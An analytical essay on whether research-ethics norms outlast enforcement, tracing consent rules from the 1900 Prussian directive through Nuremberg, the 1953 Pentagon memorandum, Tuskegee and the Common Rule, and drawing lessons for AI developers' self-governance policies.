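# How Research-Ethics Norms Have Survived or Eroded Through Technological Change, and What This Implies for AI Developers

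## The claim that norms outlast control, and how to test it

Research ethics norms are the rules scientists share about what their work may do to people, animals and the public. Some are law, some are conditions of a grant, and some are only understandings among colleagues. These rules were written for the techniques of their time, such as treating a patient on a ward, experimenting on a dog in a laboratory or growing bacteria in a flask. Then the techniques changed, and so did the people using them. Websites began to run experiments on their users, and gene editing became far more precise. The history of the older rules is relevant to artificial intelligence because companies developing it have been writing rules for themselves since 2017, and nobody yet knows how long those rules will last.

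People who hope that a norm set early will last tend to have one of two situations in mind. In the first, the lapse version, practitioners keep observing the norm after outside enforcement lapses. In the second, the spread version, the inventors of a technique lose their monopoly on it, and newcomers who had no part in making the norm observe it too. One can happen without the other. For example, a small profession might keep its habits for decades without an inspector but have no influence over a company that enters the field from outside.

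Neither version has an obvious author, but similar claims to both appear in writing about AI. In *Rob Reich* (2022), a Stanford HAI interview, the political philosopher Rob Reich argued that innovation had run far ahead of public policy, which made it "ever more important to lean on professional norms". Reich's models were the review boards of medical research and the moratorium that biologists adopted on editing human embryos with CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. This claim is much weaker than the lapse version, because Reich was discussing control that had not yet arrived, not control that had lapsed, and also asked for outside auditors.

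The closest match for the spread version of the claim is a remark by Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, in CFR's *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*. Anthropic was the first company to publish a responsible scaling policy, which ties stricter security and deployment measures to the measured risk of a model. Amodei said that the other companies "all followed suit" within a few months, so Anthropic was "able to set an example for the ecosystem". But a handful of rivals publishing similar documents does not mean that every developer behaves similarly. *Don't rely on a race to the top*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, calls this the "adoption problem": pressure to be safer does not get every relevant developer to adopt safe enough practices. Anthropic itself now claims less. In the 2026 version of its policy, it hopes to advance its recommendations for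 the industry partly by "example-setting", but declines to commit to following them alone. Imitation can also weaken standards. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research group GovAI, raises the worry that other companies will treat the revision as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

### Norm, control and discontinuity

A norm here means an expectation that practitioners share about what they may and may not do, whether or not anyone has written it down. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Psychology of Normative Cognition* uses the term similarly, for a group's rules about what is appropriate, allowed, required or forbidden. The encyclopedia's *Social Norms* (2011) sets out the philosopher Cristina Bicchieri's account, in which people prefer to conform provided that they expect others to conform and believe others think they ought to. If that is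 right, a norm can collapse without anybody changing their mind about right and wrong, because people need only conclude that everyone else has stopped following it.

If an older theory from the sociologist Talcott Parsons were right, the lapse version would follow almost automatically. Parsons held that people internalise norms through long socialisation, until breaking one brings guilt or shame and outside sanctions are no longer needed. According to the same encyclopedia entry, this is too strong as a general theory. People's personal views of what is right often predict their behaviour poorly, their beliefs about what others expect frequently predict it better, and norms can change quickly, even among strangers.

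Control is the power of someone other than the individual researcher to detect a breach and stop or punish it. The definition is deliberately broad, so that it includes ministries, funders, employers and journals that refuse papers. In Reich's own example, a researcher used CRISPR on human embryos that became babies, and colleagues shut him out of meetings while the Chinese state imprisoned him. Both responses count as control. They may show that a norm had force, but they don't show what people do without control.

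A technological discontinuity is a change in technique, scale or who can take part that the people who wrote a rule did not plan for, and that either raises the gain from breaking the rule or puts work outside its scope. A kit that lets a student do in a week what once took a specialist laboratory a year may well be one, but a faster centrifuge normally is not.

### Conduct without enforcement

There is decent evidence from outside science that norms affect behavior even when nobody enforces them. *Corruption, Norms, and Legal Enforcement* (Fisman and Miguel, 2007) examines the parking tickets of United Nations diplomats in New York. Until late 2002, diplomatic immunity let them ignore tickets without penalty, and between November 1997 and the end of 2002 they left more than 150,000 unpaid. Diplomats from every country had this immunity, so punishment alone can't explain why their records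 differed so much. Missions from Scandinavia, Canada and Japan had no unpaid violations, while Egypt's averaged 141 per diplomat per year and Kuwait's 249. Across 149 countries, diplomats from those rated more corrupt in surveys tended to have more unpaid violations.

The results so far favour the lapse version, but two others do not. Diplomats committed more violations the longer they stayed in New York, and the increase was especially large among those from low-corruption countries, which suggests that even well-behaved arrivals drifted towards local practice. In autumn 2002, the city gained the power to remove diplomatic plates from cars with several unpaid tickets, and violations fell by about 98 percent almost at once. Fisman and Miguel concluded that enforcement had a larger effect in this setting than differences in norms between countries.

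The diplomats faced only a small temptation in parking illegally, and they had formed their habits in places with some kind of enforcement. A laboratory experiment comes closer to the moment when control ends. Galbiati, Henry and Jacquemet (2018), in *Dynamic effects of enforcement on cooperation*, had people play a series of prisoner's dilemmas, games in which each player gains by defecting although both do better if both cooperate. Before each match with a new partner, a random draw decided whether defectors would pay a fine. With no fine in force, 17 percent of players opened by cooperating if their previous match had carried a fine, against 14 percent if it had not. With a fine in force, the figures were 52 and 41 percent. In the statistical analysis, past enforcement raised cooperation by about five percentage points, compared with roughly 36 for a fine in the current match.

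The fine's lingering effect passed from player to player through cooperation. Once the analysis controlled for whether a player's last partner had cooperated, the player's own experience of the fine no longer made a measurable difference. People who had met cooperators went on to cooperate with others, so a fine two matches back still mattered if the last partner had faced it. This fits Bicchieri's account well, but it is a reason for caution about the spread version. If a norm survives through contact with people who keep it, one would expect it to fail among newcomers who have little such contact. However, a few rounds of a game for money are very different from a career in research.

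### Four things that can survive

A norm can "survive" in at least four senses. Its text may last (wording). People may still follow it (observance). It may still cover the same share of the work that carries the danger it was meant to prevent (reach). The committees, inspectors and forms that apply it may still exist (machinery).

A hypothetical case shows how far these can diverge. Suppose an institute forbids anyone to grow a certain pathogen in an open flask unless a second person is in the room. The institute does 100 such experiments a year, all in flasks, and its staff follow the rule in 95. A safety committee reads the logbook every month. Then a supplier introduces a plastic chip with automatic pumps that grows the same pathogen overnight in an empty room. The rule doesn't cover the chip because it isn't an open flask. Yet chips sometimes leak, and a leak with nobody there is exactly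 the kind of accident the rule was meant to address.

| Measure | At the start | Twenty-five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Open flask", second person present | Unchanged |
| Observance | 95 of 100 covered experiments | 38 of 40 covered experiments |
| Reach | 100 of 100 relevant experiments | 40 of 1,000 relevant experiments |
| Machinery | Committee reads the logbook monthly | Committee reads the logbook monthly |

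The share of dangerous experiments with a second person in the room has fallen from 95 percent to 3.8 percent, because the rule now covers only 4 percent of them (0.95 × 0.04). An auditor who checked only the text, the committee and the compliance rate would miss this decline, since nobody repealed the rule and hardly anybody broke it.

People can avoid a norm without acting in bad faith, although bad faith makes it easier. The *Social Norms* entry describes the Ik, hunter-gatherers who, when starving, hunted alone so they wouldn't have to share their kills. They still respected the norm in a sense, since they stayed out of situations where it applied. A laboratory can likewise get around a norm by moving its work to a chip, a contractor or another country.

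Scholars of international relations have argued for years over whether norms die, and much of the disagreement depends on which of these things they count. In *Why norms rarely die*, Percy and Sandholtz (2022) examined four norms that had supposedly died: those against mercenaries, torture and unrestricted submarine warfare, and the one requiring declarations of war. They found that people had modified, replaced or stopped needing these norms, and that a norm can withstand heavy non-compliance and recover later. But they count a norm as dead only if it ceases "to exist in any form", which is a very demanding standard. In *Norm challenges and norm death*, Panke and Petersohn (2016) recognise that norms can be abolished, and examine when a successful challenge abolishes a norm and when it only limits it. Fazal and Gunitsky, in *How Norms Die*, point to challenges that come "at the edges" rather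 than head-on, and the chip is one such challenge.

Percy and Sandholtz are right that compliance alone is a poor measure of whether a norm still exists. But a norm that survives in a textbook while researchers ignore it does nothing for the patient, the animal or the neighbour of the laboratory except provide a standard to appeal to, which has some value if someone later revives the norm. The four measures allow for both points. They also resemble the measures specialists already use. Lesch and Zimmermann (2025), in *Theories of Norm Strength and Erosion in International Relations*, report that scholars judge a norm's strength by its legal character and institutions, by compliance and implementation, and by concordance, which is roughly how far people agree on it. They add that the choice of measure has often led to competing conclusions.

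### What a strong test requires

Three conditions make a historical case a strong test of the claim.

- The norm existed before the shift. Otherwise the case is about how norms begin.
- The shift raised the gain from breaking the norm. If breaking it still brought nothing, continued observance costs nobody anything and says little about commitment.
- Enforcement weakened, or failed to reach the new work. If an inspector still stood at the door, the inspector may explain the good behaviour.

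Encryption meets two of them, because the norm came first and the gain rose afterwards. Vermeer (2024), in the RAND report *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, describes how American academics and security officials reached a consensus around 1979 on limited national security review of cryptography research. Commercial demand for encryption then grew enormously, and the consensus largely disappeared over the next two decades. Export controls stayed in force for most of that period, so the episode shows that agreement can fail while control continues, but not whether agreement would have lasted without control.

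Researchers can look for work that enforcement never reached just outside a funder's authority. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a biosafety policy that would bind research funded by the US National Institutes of Health and other biomedical laboratory research at any institution that takes the agency's money. Everyone else is "encouraged" to follow the same principles. A company with no NIH funding could therefore do the same experiment without being bound by that policy, though other laws might apply.

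Control includes detection, so when control ends, the record of breaches usually ends too. Fisman and Miguel could still measure violations because New York's officers kept writing tickets that diplomats did not have to pay. In most laboratories, no one keeps a comparable record. An absence of known violations after enforcement lapses is therefore weak evidence that people still observe the norm. A case deserves more weight where some independent evidence survives, such as published papers, leaked documents or the findings of a later inquiry.

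### Ways to misread the record

People mostly remember the norms that lasted. A rule that a few laboratories agreed on and dropped within three years leaves few records and is not commemorated, so any list drawn up from memory will make norms look more durable than they are. A smaller bias works in the other direction, because scandals get news coverage that decades of quiet compliance do not.

Other norms went unbroken because nobody was able to break them. For decades, no one could keep a human embryo alive in the laboratory long enough to exceed the 14-day limit on growing them. The years before a technique exists are not evidence that researchers will follow the norm once they can break it.

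Some rules loosened for good reason. Some of the early restrictions on recombinant DNA (genetic material joined from different organisms), for example, rested on fears that later evidence did not support. A relaxation is justified when evidence shows the harm to be smaller than people had feared. Erosion is a loss of observance or reach that new evidence about the harm does not justify. Telling them apart requires asking what people learned about the danger between the strict rule and the loose one, and whether they learned it before the rule loosened or went looking for it afterwards. The answer can be mixed, because evidence of safety often appears in the same decade as a commercial reason to welcome it, which does not make the evidence false.

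### The cases

Three kinds of committee do much of the work of overseeing American research. An institutional review board (IRB) reviews research on human subjects before it starts. An institutional animal care and use committee does the same for animal experiments. An institutional biosafety committee (IBC) reviews laboratory work with genetically modified or hazardous material. The draft policy would require an IBC to have at least five members, two of them with no other tie to the institution. NIH describes the three as "foundational pillars" of institutional oversight of biomedical research. All three belong to the institutions whose work they judge, so they depend on an outside body, usually a funder or a regulator, to enforce their decisions.

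Three of the cases come from the rules behind these committees, which cover human experiments, animal experiments and recombinant DNA. The others are the 14-day limit on embryo research and the norm against heritable genome editing, meaning changes to DNA that a person's descendants would inherit. Each case has a rule that can be dated and a later shift that its drafters had not planned for. People also cite these cases as precedents for AI. Reich cites review boards and CRISPR, Amodei's company based the levels in its scaling policy on biosafety levels, and Vermeer chose genetic engineering partly because influential people were already proposing its governance as a model. Reich takes the punishment of the scientist who edited embryos as a sign of a mature profession, whereas Vermeer counts the resulting births as a failure of governance, especially since other researchers knew and did not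 intervene.

Choosing cases because people cite them favours famous norms, which are the most likely to have lasted. All five cases also come from the life sciences, where work needs cells, animals or patients that an inspector can at least find. Vermeer judges control to be far harder when what is being governed is not physical. Both biases make the sample likely to overstate how often norms survive, so a norm that eroded should count for more than one that lasted.

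## Consent rules for human experiments in Germany and the United States, 1900 to 1981

The first case is the rule that doctors may not experiment on people without their consent. Prussia, the largest German state, put that rule in writing in 1900 after a scandal over syphilis research. Albert Neisser, a professor in Breslau who had discovered the bacterium that causes gonorrhoea, wanted to use serum against syphilis, as a colleague in Berlin had recently done against diphtheria. He injected serum into eight healthy people, some of them prostitutes, and four later developed syphilis (Moll and Krischel 2023, *Die Genese des Informed Consent im Kontext der medizinischen Forschungsethik 1900–1931*). Neisser published the results himself in 1898. He conceded that the infusions might have done harm, but said he was convinced the women had caught the disease in the "normal" way.

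Newspapers and the Prussian parliament took up the case. One of Neisser's assistants said that the clinic left people alone if they expressly refused, but added that Neisser presumably knew he would not succeed by telling patients the whole truth. Moll and Krischel take this as a sign that the doctors knew they were doing wrong. In December 1900 a disciplinary court reprimanded Neisser and fined him 300 marks, and he became a full professor a few years later.

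The Prussian minister responsible for medical affairs then sent a directive to the heads of hospitals and clinics. It barred doctors from performing interventions that did not serve diagnosis, healing or immunisation on minors or anyone else without full legal capacity. People with full capacity had to give unambiguous consent after a proper explanation of the possible harm. Only the head of the institution, or someone the head had authorised, could carry out the procedure, and the patient's record had to show that the doctor had met each condition.

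The exemption for healing and immunisation was broad. Neisser had been trying to immunise people, so the directive might not have stopped him. Moll and Krischel say it failed to prevent later scandals, and give two examples. Paul Ehrlich had a new syphilis drug tried on several hundred patients without first getting their consent, and in 1912 the tuberculosis researcher Friedrich Franz Friedmann had 53 orphans vaccinated without asking their guardians. But Ehrlich was testing a treatment and Friedmann a vaccine, so both cases probably fell outside the directive. If so, the problem was that the directive covered too little, and these scandals are weak evidence about whether doctors obeyed it where it did apply.

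### The 1931 guidelines and the Nazi experiments

In the Lübeck disaster of 1930, a laboratory let live tuberculosis bacteria contaminate a vaccine, and 77 people died, most of them children. The disaster helped bring about much fuller guidelines, which the German interior minister issued in February 1931. They covered both new treatments and experiments with no therapeutic aim, and for both they required weighing risk against benefit, testing on animals first, and keeping a written record.

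The guidelines set strict rules on consent. The patient or a legal representative had to consent "in the light of relevant information provided in advance", according to the English translation in *The Nuremberg Code*, a critique of the later code. Doctors could proceed without consent only in an emergency, to save life or prevent serious harm, when they had no chance to obtain it beforehand. The guidelines also asked for particular care with anyone under 18 and condemned exploiting a person's social hardship to experiment on them. Moll and Krischel judge that the guidelines paid more attention to social conditions than either the Nuremberg Code of 1947 or the first Declaration of Helsinki. They also criticize the German text for asking for information "appropriate to the purpose", which left doctors plenty of room to decide what that meant.

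Two years later the Nazis took power, and doctors later carried out experiments, many of them murderous, on concentration camp prisoners who had not consented. Moll and Krischel hold that the guidelines remained formally valid until 1945. Others doubt that they ever had much legal force, since they were issued as a ministerial circular and not a statute. These views are compatible, because the guidelines may not have been binding even if they were never repealed.

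The postwar trial of Nazi doctors at Nuremberg did not settle whether the 1931 guidelines had still been law. Andrew Ivy, an American physiologist who testified for the prosecution, brought up the guidelines twice on the witness stand, and both times the prosecutor let the subject drop. The reasons are unclear, according to *Nuremburg and Research with Patients*, part of the final report of the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments (ACHRE), which President Clinton set up in 1994 to investigate Cold War research. If the guidelines were plainly still law, the prosecution passed up what looks like its best evidence that German doctors had known the rules.

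The episode counts against the hope that norms outlast control, whether or not the guidelines were still in force. Either doctors broke detailed rules that still applied, or the rules did not hold once they had lapsed. However, the state that had issued the guidelines now ran the camps and supplied the prisoners, so doctors were not simply left to their own judgment. The change was also political, not technical. The episode is therefore very strong evidence that well-written rules do not restrain anyone by themselves, but weaker evidence about what doctors do when the authorities merely stop watching. It is not evidence of how German doctors treated patients on ordinary wards.

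### What the Nuremberg Code required

The trial of 23 defendants, 20 of them physicians, opened before American judges in December 1946. The defence argued that the world had no clear standard for experiments on humans. The American Medical Association (AMA) had already appointed Ivy to advise the prosecution, and in September he had written a set of rules. Two days after the trial opened, the AMA adopted a version of them with three short requirements. ACHRE's *The American Expert, the American Medical Association, and the Nuremburg Medical Trial* reports that the association printed them in small type among the minutes of its meeting, where few doctors are likely to have seen them. Under cross-examination, Ivy conceded that no such rules had existed in print in America before December 1946, and said that doctors had understood them "only as a matter of common practice".

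The judges accepted his claim. In August 1947 they sentenced seven defendants to death and set out ten principles that drew heavily on Ivy's text and became known as the Nuremberg Code. The Department of Defense's *Report on Search for Human Radiation Experiment Records* (1997) reprints all ten. The first and longest makes the subject's voluntary consent "absolutely essential". Subjects must be legally able to consent and be free from force, fraud and coercion. They must know the experiment's nature, length, purpose and methods, its foreseeable hazards and its possible effects on their health. Everyone who starts, directs or helps carry out the experiment is personally responsible for making sure that the consent is good, and can't delegate that responsibility.

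The other principles concern the experiment itself. It must be expected to yield results that would benefit society and that no other method could supply, and it must build on animal studies. Researchers must be qualified, prepare properly and avoid unnecessary suffering. The risk must never exceed the humanitarian importance of the problem. Researchers may not proceed if they have reason to expect death or disabling injury, except perhaps when they are also subjects. A subject may quit after reaching a physical or mental limit. The scientist in charge must be ready to stop if continuing seems likely to injure, disable or kill a subject.

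The Code provided no means of applying its rules, and a gap in it gave researchers a reason to set it aside. Moll and Krischel report that the drafters had considered a provision to protect mentally ill patients who could not consent, but that the final text omitted it. Taken literally, the first principle ruled out all research on such patients and on children, including research meant to help them.

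### Why American researchers thought it did not apply to them

*Reassessing the Influence of the Nuremberg Code on American Medical Ethics* (Moreno, 1997) gives four reasons why American doctors took so little notice of the Code. They regarded the Nazi crimes as too extreme to have any bearing on civilised scientists. A concentration camp seemed nothing like a hospital, or even an ordinary prison. They believed that the Hippocratic tradition let the profession police itself. And children, on whom researchers had long done important work, could not meet the Code's absolute requirement of voluntary consent. Jay Katz, a scholar of research ethics, said that these doctors saw the Code as "a good code for barbarians but an unnecessary code for ordinary physicians".

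Katz thought this was a misreading. In *The Nuremberg Code and the Nuremberg Trial* (1996), he argued that the judges did not mean to limit the Code to the case before them or to exclude research as medical institutions customarily did it. He was probably right, since the judges could have convicted the defendants without writing any general principles. But a norm works only if practitioners think it applies to them, and most American researchers did not think the Code did.

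Meanwhile, there was far more research for the Code to cover. The success of antibiotics made doctors want to test other new drugs. Nuclear reactors produced radioisotopes, radioactive forms of elements that let doctors trace a substance through the body. The new Atomic Energy Commission controlled nearly the whole supply. The federal government paid for much of the research, and in 1953 NIH opened a research hospital with laboratories beside the wards. Doctors could now build careers on clinical research, and they needed wards full of patients to do so. These technological changes gave doctors more to gain from experimenting on people without asking them.

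The patients were also the people the consent norm protected least. ACHRE reviewed documents and scholarship from the period and interviewed leading medical scientists who had done research on people in the 1940s and 1950s. It found that many of them distinguished, in practice and morally, between healthy subjects and sick ones. Research on healthy volunteers had a tradition of consent going back at least to Walter Reed's experiments around 1900, while research on patients followed a tradition of trust in the doctor's wisdom and good intentions, which remained dominant until at least the 1970s.

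The Nuremberg trial had given American physicians no reason to rethink their approach to patient consent, since no defendant was accused of exploiting patients. The American Medical Association's ethics council did not specifically endorse informed consent as part of ordinary treatment until 1981. In the early 1950s, however, the sociologist Renée Fox studied physicians on a metabolic research ward and found them highly sensitive to the ethical dilemmas of their work. She described the principle behind their concern in words that paraphrased the Nuremberg Code. Her study is evidence that the norm influenced physicians without anyone enforcing it, although it covers only one ward.

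### The secret memorandum of 1953

The Code's most attentive American readers were, unexpectedly, in the national security establishment. During the war, government doctors had injected plutonium into hospital patients, apparently to learn what exposure was safe for laboratory workers. The Atomic Energy Commission inherited that problem. In April 1947 its general manager wrote that research on patients should offer some hope of helping them, and that two doctors must certify in writing that each patient had understood and agreed. A second letter, in November, demanded the patient's "complete and informed consent in writing". Moreno could not show that the trial had prompted either letter. The files do show that officials worried about lawsuits and publicity. In March 1947 the commission's medical and public relations staff had recommended keeping a paper on the injections classified.

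The letters did not circulate widely. In 1951 an information officer at Los Alamos, the commission's own weapons laboratory, had to write to ask for its policy on human experiments.

The military argument began with a plan for a nuclear-powered aircraft. Its designers needed to know how much radiation a crew could stand, and in 1949 their medical advisers recommended tests on human volunteers. When the idea of using prisoners came up at a meeting in 1950, Shields Warren, the commission's head of biology and medicine, objected that Americans had only recently "got through trying Germans for doing exactly the same thing". The proposal stalled, but the Air Force still wanted the data. From 1951 it paid for tests of the mental and physical performance of cancer patients who were receiving radiation treatment in Houston. According to its project description, quoted in the Department of Defense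 report, the direct approach would be to experiment on people, but "top military authority" had forbidden it. The Air Force paid for the measurements and not for the radiation, so this was not a breach. But it shows how a ban on using healthy volunteers can lead researchers to study sick people instead.

By 1952 the Pentagon had become more worried about Soviet chemical and biological weapons. Stephen Jackson, a Defense Department lawyer, advised that it would have to adopt the Nuremberg principles in full because they "already had international juridical sanction". On 26 February 1953, Defense Secretary Charles Wilson signed a memorandum that adopted them almost word for word. In some ways the memorandum, the Department of Defense's *Use of Human Volunteers in Experimental Research* (1953), was stricter than the Nuremberg principles. It required volunteers to sign their consent in front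 of a witness, prohibited any use of prisoners of war and dropped the exception for doctors who experiment on themselves. The head of the Army, Navy or Air Force had to approve each experiment in writing and inform the Secretary of Defense.

The memorandum was also Top Secret, and it applied only to research on atomic, biological and chemical warfare. It went to the heads of the three services, with copies to the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the department's research board. The day after Wilson signed it, an official at the board asked permission to copy it for the five committees that dealt with human experiments, but was refused. The government did not declassify it until August 1975.

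The memorandum's reach varied by service. In the Army, it had reached at least some researchers by May 1953, but a year later the Army Surgeon General described the policy as a "non-mandatory guide" for outside contractors. The Navy already required voluntary participation and its Secretary's approval, and investigators in the 1990s found no record that the memorandum went further than the Secretary's office. In the Air Force, it reached half a dozen senior offices, and known records don't show it going further.

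Some Army researchers knew the rule and avoided it. In August 1953, six months after the Pentagon adopted the Code, they submitted seven projects for approval, five of them on nerve agents. They did not submit Operation Top Hat, a test in Alabama of ways to decontaminate people exposed to mustard gas, nerve gas and biological agents, because they had labelled it a "local field exercise". According to the National Academies' *Veterans at Risk* (1993), the soldiers who took part had not volunteered and were not informed. A later Army inquiry concluded that the Army's guidelines had never specified which experiments needed approval, and that this loophole permitted "selective compliance".

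### What the advisory committee found

Most of this became public only because of ACHRE. Newspaper articles in November 1993 about the plutonium patients led Clinton to set up the committee, and he gave it access to thousands of pages of formerly secret documents. *The Human Radiation Experiments* (1996), the published edition of ACHRE's report, says the federal government sponsored nearly 4,000 human radiation experiments between 1944 and 1974, most of them with very low doses of radioactive tracers. The Defense Department's search, which ran to 1994, found about 2,600 possible studies, or 2,389 after duplicates and errors were removed. Many of those were routine medicine. These totals don't show how many people were harmed or how many experiments were done without consent.

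The committee found that senior officials had known about the Nuremberg Code and had discussed it several times. But the American Institute of Physics (AIP) reported in a 1995 summary that agencies often neither published their consent guidelines nor passed them on to the people running experiments. Researchers could hardly follow a policy they had not been shown, so the 1953 memorandum is a poor test of whether scientists keep to a norm when nobody makes them. It is a much better example of officials having a written rule that was not followed in practice.

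The committee also examined research in its own time. ACHRE's *Executive summary and guide to final report* describes a review of consent forms and study documents, as well as interviews with nearly 1,900 outpatients across the country. Moreno, who worked on the committee's staff, reports that the research subjects among them varied in how well they understood their studies, but that trust in the doctors and hospitals was widespread. Patients with such trust are unlikely to notice when a doctor has explained too little.

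### Harvard, Beecher and Tuskegee

In 1961, administrators at Harvard Medical School noticed a new clause in their Army research contracts that essentially repeated the Nuremberg Code. The Army had real power over the researchers because it funded their work. Joseph Gardella, an assistant dean, replied that the Code had been written with Nazi atrocities in mind and was "not necessarily pertinent" to American research. He also doubted that sick people could understand complex information. A colleague, Henry Beecher, agreed to draft a statement of Harvard's own principles, and the Army soon let the school use them in place of the Code.

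The World Medical Association had been discussing a research code since 1954, and in 1964 it adopted the Declaration of Helsinki. The Declaration called for a subject's free consent "after he has been informed", in writing as a rule, but it was more flexible than the Nuremberg Code where the research might benefit the patient. Medical researchers had largely written it. They had not learned that experiments on patients were safer than people had feared, so the loosening was not justified on that ground. Some revision was needed, however, because the Nuremberg Code had no provision for children and others who can't consent.

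Beecher, who had helped Harvard get rid of the Code, then published the most damaging account of American researchers' conduct. His 1966 article in the *New England Journal of Medicine* presented 22 studies, all from mainstream medical journals, that he considered unethical or questionably ethical. The National Academies' *Preserving Public Trust* (2001) describes one in which researchers injected hepatitis virus into children seeking admission to the Willowbrook State School in New York. Their parents had consented, but probably without proper information, and under the fear that the school would otherwise turn their children away.

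Beecher picked his 22 cases by hand, so they can't show how common such studies were. David Rothman's *Strangers at the Bedside* reports that Beecher also reviewed 100 consecutive studies published in 1964 in what he called an excellent journal, and that 12 seemed unethical to him. This was one man's judgment of one journal, but the researchers had printed their methods openly and the editors had accepted them, which suggests that neither expected any trouble. Beecher left out the researchers' names but alerted the *New York Times* and other publications in advance, and the press covered the experiments in detail.

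Researchers did little to punish colleagues who broke the rules. Chester Southam injected live cancer cells into patients at a Brooklyn hospital without telling them what the cells were. The case became a public scandal, but ACHRE notes that the American Association for Cancer Research elected him vice president in 1967 and that he became its president the next year. Neisser's career had similarly survived.

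In the 1930s, the US Public Health Service began the Tuskegee study, which followed Black men with syphilis in Alabama for forty years to see what the disease did without treatment. The men received free medical examinations, but nobody told them about their illness. Doctors had only weak and toxic remedies when the study began, but penicillin later provided a cure. The researchers could have treated the men, which would have ended the study, but they continued it. According to the University of Missouri–Kansas City, they sometimes stopped other doctors from treating the men. Many of the men died of syphilis.

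The tenth principle of the Nuremberg Code, which requires a scientist to stop an experiment when continuing is likely to injure or kill, applied directly to the Tuskegee syphilis study. The study continued for 25 years after the Code was issued, and for six years after the Surgeon General, who heads the Public Health Service, began requiring ethical review from researchers the service funded. It ended only after the press exposed it in 1972.

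### From the doctor's conscience to the review board

When it opened in 1953, the NIH research hospital set up one of the first committees to review experiments on people, an early part of the system that replaced trust in the individual doctor. The hospital's rules required doctors to obtain a patient's "voluntary agreement based on informed understanding", but required a signature only for unusually hazardous procedures. Sedenberg and Hoffmann (2016), in *Recovering the History of Informed Consent for Data Science and Internet Industry Research Ethics*, write that the hospital's medical board did not want to burden professionals who had codes of their own. The hospital's lawyer spent more than a decade pressing for paperwork that would protect the hospital from lawsuits. Sedenberg and Hoffmann also trace the phrase "informed consent" in American research to these rules, though the Atomic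 Energy Commission had used it six years earlier.

After that, the government attached more conditions to federal research money. In 1966 the Surgeon General made ethical review a condition of every Public Health Service research grant and told institutions to keep documentary evidence of consent. He did not define informed consent, but the Department of Health, Education and Welfare did in a 1971 guide that listed six elements. Researchers had to explain the procedures and say which were experimental, describe the risks, describe the benefits, disclose any better alternatives, offer to answer questions, and tell subjects that they could withdraw at any time. This right to withdraw was broader than the Nuremberg Code's right to stop, which applied once a subject had reached a physical or mental limit.

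In May 1974, two years after the Tuskegee story broke, the US Department of Health, Education, and Welfare issued regulations that required any institution seeking its research funds to have a committee approve each proposal first. The same year, Congress passed the National Research Act, which required these committees, called institutional review boards, for funded research and created a national commission to identify ethical principles for research on human subjects. The commission's Belmont Report, published in 1979, named three: respect for persons, beneficence and justice. Respect for persons means treating people as able to decide for themselves, and the report applied it mainly through informed consent. The Belmont Report warned researchers against presenting information too quickly or in a disorganized way, and suggested that they sometimes test whether subjects had understood.

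In 1981 the department, by then called Health and Human Services, revised its regulations in line with the commission's work. The revised rules covered research that the department conducted or funded, and exempted several kinds of low-risk study, such as many surveys. A company that paid for its own research could fall outside the rules unless another agency, such as the Food and Drug Administration, regulated it. This gap became important once websites began to experiment on their users. In 1991 more than a dozen other federal departments and agencies adopted the core of the regulations as the Common Rule, according to a timeline from Missouri Western State University.

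The Nuremberg Code left each researcher to judge the quality of a subject's consent, whereas the 1974 rules required him to satisfy a review board before he began. An institution without a board could lose its funding. How much conduct improved is hard to measure, because the Public Health Service did not require its grantees to keep records of consent until 1966.

### Whether the Nuremberg Code failed

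The Code mostly failed to restrain American researchers in its first two decades. Moreno cites the legal scholar George Annas, who found that no American court mentioned the Code until 1973 and that national security generally took precedence when the two conflicted. When Moreno wrote, the Supreme Court had discussed the Code in only one case, and only in dissent. In that case, the Court did not allow an Army sergeant to sue over an illegal drug experiment the Army had conducted on him.

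Moreno himself is less critical. He argues that it is a mistake to expect a code to change a profession at once, and that the idea of consent "proved hard to ignore" even while researchers tried to weaken it. People first thought it applied to prisoners, then to all healthy subjects, then to patients who could not benefit from an experiment, and finally to patients who might. He attributes this expansion to "a growth in moral perception".

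The Nuremberg Code may have helped bring about the enforcement of consent, but funding conditions and scandal fit the timing better. The Atomic Energy Commission had a written consent rule for patients in 1947, but it made little difference outside headquarters. The Army left clinical research out of its consent regulation until 1973, the year after newspapers reported the Tuskegee syphilis study. Researchers as a group came under the consent rule when funders made review a condition of grants, which they did while newspapers were reporting on researchers' conduct. Funding and scandal don't explain why officials chose to enforce consent instead of requiring only competent doctors or safer procedures. The Code and the rules that followed it probably did influence that choice, because they had already set out what a subject must know.

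A stronger defence of the Code is that it supplied the standard for judging later abuses. The clearest example is Shields Warren, who invoked the trial when he opposed the plan to irradiate prisoners. ACHRE also had to ask how scientists had reconciled their conduct with the Code. Beecher is a poor example, because he doubted the Code's consent rule and had more faith in a responsible doctor than in a patient's consent. The German guidelines of 1931 would have made an excellent standard at Nuremberg, but the prosecutors hardly used them. An old text helps only if someone with influence uses it, which did not happen for the men at Tuskegee until 1972.

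The written requirement for consent has lasted. The World Medical Association revised the Declaration of Helsinki nine times up to 2013, by Moll and Krischel's count, and again in October 2024, sixty years after the first version. The declaration still requires free and informed consent, and since 1975 it has also called for review by an ethics committee.

Newer fields also borrow the language. McKee (2023), in *Human Participants in AI Research*, takes three of his four proposed principles for AI researchers from the Belmont Report and its successors. He also used a language model to check papers from two large AI conferences, one from 2021 to 2022 and the other from 2021 to 2023. Of the papers that collected original data from people, about 26 percent reported independent ethical review and 17.5 percent reported consent. Some of the others may have obtained consent without reporting it.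 McKee points out that reporting consent is standard practice in psychology.

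## Human-subjects rules and online experiments, 2012 to 2026

The consent rules that American researchers had to follow by 1991 were enforced mainly through federal funding. Over the next two decades, a lot of experimentation on people moved to companies that did not need that funding. A company could change what hundreds of thousands of people saw on its website and record what they did next, without meeting any of them. Engineers and data scientists ran these experiments more often than doctors did, and few of the subjects knew they were in an experiment.

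### Who counts as a human subject

The Common Rule protects human subjects, so its scope depends on how it defines them. The Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) defines a human subject as a living individual about whom a researcher either obtains information through intervention or interaction with the person, or obtains, uses or generates identifiable private information.

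The rules define intervention to include manipulating someone's environment for research purposes, and interaction to mean communication or contact. Information is private if it concerns behaviour in a setting where people can reasonably expect not to be watched or recorded, or if people gave it for a specific purpose and expect it not to be made public, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the researcher knows whose it is or can readily find out. Research is a systematic investigation "designed to develop or contribute to generalizable knowledge".

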